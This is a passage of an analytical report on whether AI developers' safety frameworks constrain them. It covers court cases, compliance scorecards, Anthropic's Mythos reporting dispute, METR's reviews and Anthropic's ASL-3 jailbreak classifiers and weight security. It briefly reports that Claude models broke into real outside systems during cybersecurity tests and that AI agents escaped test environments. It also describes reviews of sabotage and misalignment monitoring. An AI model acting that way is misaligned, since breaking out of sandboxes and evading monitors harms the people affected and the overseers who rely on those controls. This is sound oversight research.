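Two federal courts have reached opposite results on two separate designations. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and that the secretary had violated the statute behind one designation.

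On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have had "noble intentions" but held that the statute applies to what a company does, whatever its reasons. The majority reasoned that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude and might use them to block work that the department considered authorised. Lin had found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military was running it. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic could still train restrictions into a future model.

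Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, though other federal agencies may use Claude.

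The consequences of refusing the Pentagon could discourage other developers from putting limits in writing. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, though no court has confirmed the figure. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can keep a promise of safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

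### Why outsiders hear more about refusals

Companies and their ethics staff have reason to publicize the projects they turn down on ethical grounds. When a company approves a doubtful project, customers see the product but seldom learn that a reviewer objected. Google's first progress report fits this pattern, since it described products and research that the company had paused or changed and gave only a total for the rest.

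Publicly known cases can give a misleading picture of how often a company refuses contentious projects. Suppose a company reviews 25 seriously contentious projects, refusing five and approving 20. It announces four of the refusals, and leaks reveal two of the approvals. Outsiders who know only these six cases might conclude that the company refuses two-thirds of contentious projects, when it refuses one-fifth. If three of the five refusals would have happened anyway for legal or commercial reasons, the principles changed two of the 25 decisions, or 8%.

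Some refusals also stay secret, since customers may insist on confidentiality and staff may drop an idea before anyone reviews it. If the company in the example had announced only one refusal, outsiders would know of three cases, and the apparent refusal rate would fall to one in three. That is still higher than the true rate, but a company that hid nearly all its refusals could appear to refuse less often than it does.

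The president and the defence secretary publicised Anthropic's refusal, and the lawsuit then put the emails on the public record. That record also shows that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions, which a company would be unlikely to advertise. Such lawsuits are rare, so outsiders can learn about similar decisions at most companies only if those companies report more. Microsoft already counts its sensitive-use cases. If it also published how many it approved, changed and refused, and which requirement led to each refusal, outsiders could begin to estimate how often its principles affect its decisions.

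## What do safety frameworks require, and do companies comply?

Safety frameworks commit companies fairly firmly to procedures, such as testing a model and writing up the results, but much more loosely to any particular decision. It is hard to tell whether companies keep even the firm commitments, because published scorecards mostly grade what companies choose to disclose. Reviewers who saw internal material at Anthropic learned things missing from its public documents, but Anthropic could redact parts of their reviews.

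### What the twelve frameworks promise

In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded all twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each company and criterion, SaferAI published a score, the passages it was based on, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

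Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores rate documents, so a company that tests carefully but writes little down would do badly. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation.

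To find out what was achievable, they combined the best score any company had earned on each criterion into one hypothetical company, which scored 54%. Suppose one company gets 50% on the first criterion and 10% on the second, and another gets the reverse. Each averages 30%, but a company that matched the better score on each criterion would get 50%. A real developer could therefore score three times the median by adopting what its competitors have already put in writing.

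Companies could improve most by copying each other in governance, where the imaginary company scores 75% and the median is 20%. Hiring a risk officer or an internal auditor needs no scientific advance. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. In analysing and evaluating risk, even the imaginary company scores 39%, which suggests that some of the methods do not exist yet.

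All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most avoided committing to the biggest steps, such as pausing development, by using phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". They also tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them in advance. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can hardly use such a text to predict a company's decisions, or to tell afterwards whether the company kept its commitments.

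A company that promises to consider a pause "as appropriate" keeps the promise whether or not it pauses, so even perfect compliance would not show whether the promise affected its decisions. Stelling and colleagues think current frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. Frameworks used internally can still change decisions, but outsiders would need evidence from inside the company to tell whether they did.

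### From a test score to a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is among the more detailed, but it still relies on people's judgement at every step between a test and a release. If a new model beats the preset score on an automated biology test, the Safety Advisory Group might dismiss the test as too easy, ask for a laboratory study, or find that the model has crossed the High threshold and assess its safeguards. If the group finds the safeguards inadequate, OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice and release the model.

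OpenAI could therefore follow its own procedure and still respond to the same test score with an ordinary launch, a launch with extra safeguards, a delay, or a launch against the group's advice.

In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the non-profit Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to take away its leaders' power to override the company's safety advisory group. That would probably help less than it sounds, because the leaders also appoint the group's members and could choose people who agree with them. Leaders can also use the power to be more cautious than the group. Requiring OpenAI to publish each rejection of the group's advice, with its reasons, would restrict the company less and give outsiders something to check.

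### Sixteen companies and the White House

The most direct study of compliance covers eight earlier voluntary commitments, which seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of flaws, share information about risks, help users recognise AI-generated content and protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

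*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a word-for-word excerpt from their text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, were enough to show compliance.

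OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, with an average of 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. That commitment had three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insiders who might steal them, and limits on which staff can access them. Together, the sixteen companies earned about eight of 48 possible points. Eleven earned none, and the other five were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

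Some of the low marks are unfair. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and security teams have good reason not to describe their defences. Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories largely do not develop models, so the commitment on model weights hardly applied to them. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence.

The high scores may also give companies too much credit. Wang and colleagues supplemented their own reading with a search tool, which they asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before anyone signed, so a company could earn points for work it was already doing. Wang and colleagues ask that future signatories report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can judge whether anything changed.

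### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and publishes its index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts used this evidence to grade each company from A to F in each area, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

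| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

All three scorecards rank the top companies in a similar order, with Anthropic or OpenAI first on each. The panel's criticisms also resemble SaferAI's. It found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-makers. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, it found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. It also criticised four leading companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause.

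The grades reflect more than compliance. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework, yet both got a D- for safety frameworks, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Companies also earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, though they had promised to do neither. A drop of one grade may mean that the company behaved worse, that it disclosed less, or that the panel expected more than it did six months earlier.

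### What a disclosure score can miss

Both scorecards depend mostly on what companies tell the public. Wang and colleagues left out leaks and press reports so that each company controlled its own score. The Future of Life Institute added benchmark results, which outsiders can check by testing a model, and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered.

A company with excellent security that says nothing about it scores zero on model-weight security, and one that describes a weak programme in a blog post may get full marks. Scores can also be wrong without anyone intending to mislead. Anthropic promises in its policy to maintain classifiers, automatic filters that block dangerous requests, to keep users from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, Anthropic's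 *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that the company had not noticed earlier. The company raised its earlier assessment of that risk.

During those eleven months, a reviewer working from public documents would probably have recorded the safeguard as in place, and so would Anthropic. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but it shows that a score based on a company's own statements can be no more accurate than the company's knowledge of itself. GovAI welcomes the transparency of the Risk Reports but similarly warns that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

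### Did Anthropic report on Mythos late?

In February 2026 Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model it initially kept off general sale because it was skilled at attacking software. Critics accuse the company of publishing its discussion of the model's risks later than its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required. A promise about when to publish a document should be among the easiest to check.

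Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. When Anthropic publicly deployed a model that it determined was "significantly more capable" than any covered in its latest Risk Report, section 3.1 required it to publish a discussion of how the new model changed the report's analysis. It had to do the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

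Anthropic deployed Mythos internally on the day the policy took effect, then gave it to a small group of outside companies. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, under which firms such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft would use Mythos to find and fix flaws in software, and it extended access to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic said in the announcement that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. On the same day, 42 days after the internal deployment, it published a risk update on how a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with that organisation's systems or safety research.

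*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a post on an online forum, argues that the release to partners was probably a breach. It says that if giving Mythos to 40 organisations was a public deployment, then giving it to some of the world's largest software companies weeks earlier was one too. Anthropic seems to have thought that the clause applied by 7 April, because the system card published with the model cites the clause and calls Mythos significantly more capable than its predecessor.

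One commenter replied that a deployment is public only when members of the general public can use the model, which they could not in April. On this view, the paragraph in the system card may have been left over from a draft written when Anthropic still planned a general release. The clause would not have applied until Mythos-class models went on general sale in June, so Anthropic would have published two months early. Another commenter, tired of this kind of defence, complained that Anthropic implies a promise and then retreats to the literal wording when people hold the company to it.

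The 30-day rule is harder to apply. If Anthropic determined on 24 February that Mythos posed significant extra risks, the deadline was 26 March and it published 12 days late. If it made that determination after about 8 March, it published on time. If it never did, the rule did not apply. The policy set no date by which Anthropic had to make the determination, so the company could choose when the 30 days began.

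The word "significant" is also hard to interpret. Anthropic judged the risk of harmful autonomous actions by Mythos to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to interpret the clause, and it answered that a clear increase over earlier models should count. The author was less sure, because a large increase in a tiny risk may still leave the risk small, and called this half of the charge "iffy".

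This fits what Orchard and Wiener call interpretive contestation. Anthropic's policy makes its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for both interpreting its terms and implementing it, so that officer could settle the question. A ruling would at least have told outsiders which reading the company used.

No reply from Anthropic appears in the discussion under the post. The closest is Dario Amodei's October answer to a different critic, Nathan Calvin, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote that the company had offered Mythos-class models only to "a limited set of partners" before June, and presented this as a commercial sacrifice. His description fits the narrower reading of "public", but he was not discussing the reporting clause.

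Anthropic has since reworded the clause. On 2 April, five days before the announcement, it changed the clause to compare internal models with those in an earlier Risk Report instead of with public models. On 26 May it "refined" the approach to reports on individual models and did not mention Mythos in its note on the change. The July text limits the rule on internal models to risks from misalignment (models pursuing harmful aims of their own) and from automated research, so risks from chemical and biological weapons no longer trigger it. Section 3.1 still doesn't define public deployment or give a date for the determination.

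Anthropic broke both rules on the strict reading and neither on the lenient one. The delay probably did little harm, as the post's author acknowledges, but the author worries that a company unable to follow a simple checklist will do worse with harder judgements. The author's first proposed fix was to define a public deployment precisely enough that several disinterested observers would agree on whether a release counts.

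### What METR could check

Reviewers with access to internal records could settle a question like this one, but Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its officers, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the cuts are that extensive. Since April 2026 the trust can also request a review. In July Anthropic narrowed one internal check by promising the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

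METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March, METR (2026) reviewed two successive drafts of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later draft. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from models automating research was very low, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

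METR's October 2026 review was its most critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

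This is good evidence that a reviewer with more access can reach a different view from one who reads only the published text. But the three reviewers worked solely from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have cut any part of the review or vetoed it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes to wording and method in response to the company's comments.

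A deeper review followed on 5 November, after four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

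Two careful readers could disagree about such a finding under the July wording of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to reach double its earlier rate, provided it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. METR estimated in November that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, and attributed much of the speed-up to AI. That is close to a doubling, but benchmarks measure only part of what models can do, and Anthropic must still judge what caused the change and whether it will continue.

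Readers cannot review the evidence themselves because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He accepted that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work". The concern about helping other developers is serious, since publishing methods for faster AI research could raise the risk that the review was meant to measure, but the redactions still leave the public having to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

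METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, although AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Critics doubt that an organisation can check a company whose cooperation it depends on. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, but finds the arrangement far less independent than bank supervision. METR's findings in May and October suggest it is willing to criticise Anthropic. Its dependence matters more for its access, because a company that disliked a review could decline the next one.

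The best sign that outside checking changes what a company knows comes from Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests. In July the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems outside the company. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR did not discover the fourth case, but Anthropic might not have looked at those transcripts again if it had not been preparing to share them.

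Reviews have had less chance to affect releases. METR published its two reviews of the August report 67 and 83 days after the report, when Anthropic had already been using the models for months. METR has also begun to assess several developers at once. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

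### Duties in law

Californian and European law now attach penalties to some of these promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers' frameworks to cover models used internally, and it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, and the vague wording they found gives a company's lawyers room to dispute one. A company that promises less is also harder to fine, so the law may discourage specific promises.

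Developers can also choose which of their documents the law applies to. In its February policy, Anthropic said it meets its duties under laws such as SB 53 through "separate compliance frameworks", and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose. The Mythos clause is in Anthropic's voluntary policy, so even a clear breach of it might not violate SB 53. Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility.

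New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Its duties begin in 2027, so the only developer behavior it could have affected so far is preparation.

European regulators have more power. Companies that sign the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, including details that the public doesn't see. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

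No regulator appears to have fined a developer for breaking its own framework. The first case may come from the European Commission, which planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, including tests of this kind, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the Act would not cover the testing of models before release, which is part of what safety frameworks are meant to control.

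### Auditors by the end of the year

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The promise is part of a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September. The accord goes further than the 2023 White House commitments, which Wang and colleagues found included no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

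The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Until then, an auditor can check a company only against the company's own rules. This would still be useful where the rules are definite, such as OpenAI's requirement to run its tests before every covered deployment. But an auditor who has to apply a phrase like "as appropriate" is in much the same position as SaferAI.

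Auditors will also need access to working records and permission to publish their findings. Anthropic promises to commission a review, about once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but it does not promise in the policy to publish the result. An auditor could settle part of the Mythos dispute with one internal record showing whether and when Anthropic determined that the model posed significant extra risks.

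## Have safety frameworks changed what developers test and protect against?

Safety frameworks have changed some of the safeguards developers build, and the best-documented example is Anthropic's protection against biological weapons. In May 2025 the company launched Claude Opus 4 with filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. An employee who helped run Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) says the filters would have been weaker without a policy very like it. Frameworks have had a more mixed effect on testing. They largely determine which dangers a developer tests for, but OpenAI reportedly cut its testing time sharply while it had a framework, and the tests often can't show whether a model is dangerous.

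### What ASL-3 required

At the time, Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every model before Opus 4 ran under ASL-2. According to Anthropic, those safeguards included training models to refuse dangerous requests and defending against opportunistic theft. The stricter ASL-3 safeguards applied when a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To judge this, Anthropic compared what such people could do with the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023. It assumed they had money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge.

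ASL-3 had one standard for misuse and another for theft. Under the first, the deployment standard, Anthropic had to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Staff had to work out how someone might misuse the model, build several layers of defence, have testers attack them, and fix any breach quickly. The same requirements applied to copies running on partners' computers.

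The security standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attempts to steal the model's weights. It covered attempts by criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not by governments that target Anthropic specifically.

Under the version of the RSP in force in May 2025, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold, and protect it accordingly, unless it could make a positive case that the model was well short of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough.

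Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests related to weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers told the company that the model's performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic called its decision to activate the protections precautionary, but it had little choice under its own policy once it concluded that it couldn't rule out the danger.

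### Filters on requests and answers

The main new defence against misuse was a set of classifiers, which are language models trained to recognise dangerous exchanges. Staff described prohibited uses, acceptable uses that touch on the same subjects, and plainly harmless uses. They generated artificial requests and answers from these descriptions and trained the classifiers to tell the three kinds apart. The classifiers check users' messages and Claude's answers, and can block an answer while Claude is writing it.

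Anthropic built the classifiers to stop "universal jailbreaks", which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Biosecurity specialists had advised the company that someone trying to build a weapon would need help over a long period and many exchanges, so a trick that works once is much less useful to that person than one that works every time. The classifiers do not aim to block single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin, and at launch they covered only biological weapons.

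Other measures catch what the classifiers miss. Slower and more powerful classifiers check past exchanges for signs of a jailbreak, and Anthropic pays outsiders who report one. When staff learn of a new jailbreak, they can have a language model write many variations of it and train the classifiers on those. Organisations that Anthropic has vetted can get exemptions for legitimate work that the classifiers would otherwise block.

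All this has a price for the company. The classifiers need extra computing power, and they sometimes block harmless requests, which annoys paying customers.

### Making the weights slow to steal

Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls. Any employee who needs the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for temporary access. Staff laptops run only approved software. Anthropic says many of these controls follow the practice of other security-conscious companies.

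The limits on outgoing data, known as egress bandwidth controls, are more unusual. A model's weights are large, so a thief who can only send data out slowly needs a long time to steal them. Copying out two terabytes of weights would take about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second, which would give the security team far longer to notice. Anthropic called its first version of these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them.

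The security standard also called for roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or related jobs. Anthropic reported 5.2%, which barely meets the target, and a company has some freedom in deciding which jobs are related to security.

### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs). He later advised Anthropic on carrying out its own RSP and joined the company full-time in January 2025. In a personal account published in February 2026, he wrote that he believes Anthropic's models are more resistant to jailbreaks, for the uses its classifiers cover, than they would have been without something very much like the RSP.

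Part of the effect was on research. Karnofsky says researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because the RSP created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

He puts more weight on coordination. A classifier that works in the laboratory protects nobody until other departments help deploy it. Engineers had to build it into the systems that serve customers and keep it fast and cheap. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked requests, decide on exemptions, and make sure that partners hosting Claude ran the same filters. These people had different managers and disagreed about what was dangerous, and most were busy with other work. Everyone knew about the goal, and anyone who endangered it met resistance, because the company had publicly declared it and its leaders supported it. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in many of the relevant decisions and met regularly with the departments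 involved.

Anthropic also published a report on its deployment safeguards, which Karnofsky helped to write. It describes the classifiers, the later checks and the exemptions for some users. Karnofsky says that when colleagues afterwards proposed granting an exemption or changing a classifier, someone often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This made staff reluctant to weaken a safeguard even when outsiders would not otherwise have heard about it, though they could still do so for a good reason.

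A former OpenAI employee told a reporter in 2025 that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was hard to know what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was responsible. This is one person's experience, but a framework can hardly coordinate departments whose staff don't know what is in it.

### How much the account proves

Karnofsky saw the work from inside, but he is not neutral. He helped invent this kind of policy and works for the company he praises. He was also defending version 3 of the RSP, whose development he had led and which relies more on public goals than on promises to pause. An account that credits public goals with most of the effect supports that change.

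He is also unsure whether protecting against this particular danger was worth the effort, and he thinks the security work had mixed results. Someone who only wanted to advertise the policy would have left these doubts out. They don't undermine his claim about its influence, since a policy can change what a company works on even if the work turns out not to be worthwhile.

Documents from the time support him on the classifiers. In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan for ASL-3 that included classifiers to screen requests and answers, slower checks afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The plan was not binding, but the company launched much the same system seven months later. The plan's long list of security controls does not include limits on outgoing data, so the documents are weaker evidence for those limits.

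Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4, but under ASL-2, because Sonnet 4 had improved less on the weapons tests. The two models had the same makers, leaders and publicity, but only Opus 4, which came close to the threshold, got the new protections. General caution alone would not explain the difference, but cost might, because a careful company without a framework could also have put expensive filters only on its most capable model.

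Karnofsky's account is therefore good evidence that the RSP strengthened the classifiers, but the eleven-month gap in coverage shows that they did not always work.

### Who counted as a thief?

Anthropic's staff disagreed about what "ASL-3 security" meant. According to Karnofsky, some believed it required that even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights be unable to steal them, while others believed it did not cover such employees.

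The disagreement mattered because the two readings called for very different work. Karnofsky thinks the strict goal was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the looser one even without the limits on outgoing data, which were the main focus of its security effort. If he is right, much of that effort went into a control that the looser goal did not require, and the company still could not realistically have met the strict one.

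Karnofsky says the RSP led Anthropic to expand its security team faster, which he considers good. But he worries that the focus on model weights drew attention away from duller improvements that would have protected the company against many kinds of attack. A difference of interpretation like those Orchard and Wiener describe may therefore have affected what a whole department worked on.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic settled which insiders its security measures had to protect against, choosing the looser standard. Until then, its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A new footnote excluded everyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights.

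In its changelog, Anthropic argued that the danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that a universal jailbreak would allow this more easily than a theft would. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons but weaker for the other kind of model ASL-3 covered, one able to do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic said the main danger from such a model was that it might sabotage the company's work, but a rival could also steal it to speed up less careful research.

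The timing makes it hard to judge compliance. Anthropic's ASL-3 report measures its controls only against the amended standard. Those controls may also have met the earlier one, or the company may have had temporary measures in place. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic changed the footnote to clarify its policy or because it would otherwise have fallen short.

The dispute later spread outside the company. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Habryka pointed out that Claude's weights are stored in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An executive at one of those companies could order a team to copy them. Since the standard required protection against corporate espionage teams, Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach.

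Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, without exception. Another Anthropic employee, apparently Karnofsky, replied that the May amendment had put this threat out of scope because people with authorised access at a partner count as insiders. Habryka and the people he had consulted understood "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, or at most its contractors. He estimated that the company's definition excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he had expected 50 to 100. The second employee doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access, but promised to push for clearer wording.

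Habryka thought such a theft unlikely, with about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would attempt one within a year. The standard's unclear wording is more worrying. Six months after Anthropic said it had met the standard, informed readers still disagreed about whom it was meant to keep out.

### Which dangers developers test for

Thresholds shape what a developer tests because staff have to find out whether a model has reached them. Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, staff had to map the most likely ways someone could cause harm with a model and design tests for each. Anthropic's testers, like OpenAI's, used versions of the model that rarely refuse, and they took into account the tools an attacker would have. They also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing.

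Developers may stop testing for a danger after removing it from their frameworks. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it dropped persuasion, such as the use of a model for mass political manipulation, from the dangers it assesses before release. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided about the new framework, with some welcoming its clearer risk categories and greater attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards.

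A framework can also make testing worse. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic later concluded that this schedule had led teams to test frequently when they should have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. This is persuasive evidence that the policy influenced staff, because the company was admitting to an effect it did not want.

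In the same review, Anthropic listed its own lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, partly to improve their quality. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. Tests in one area had not been designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. The company said that none of this had created much risk. It responded partly by tracking compliance more closely and loosening the rules.

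Developers started testing models for biological dangers without a framework requiring it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nine months before it published its first framework, and before the release it had outside specialists test whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons. The frameworks added a rule about which safeguards should follow from the test results.

### Why the biology tests gave no clear answer

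In February 2026, Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high either.

A test can help rule out a danger without being able to confirm it. As an invented example, suppose that 95% of models able to help a novice build a weapon would pass a written biology exam, as would 80% of models that know the facts but could not get a novice through the laboratory work. A failed exam multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or a quarter. A pass multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, which barely changes them. Anthropic could therefore rule out the danger while models were failing such exams, but it learned little from the exams once models began to pass.

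Laboratory experiments should be more informative, because researchers can see whether novices complete the practical steps with a model's help. Anthropic supported a large trial of this kind, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Nine months after the launch of Opus 4, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

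Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required safeguards whenever the company could not rule out the danger, so the policy could work without a clear test result. But Anthropic had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and rival companies to act, and it concedes that its uncertainty left it with only a weak case.

### OpenAI's "High" ratings

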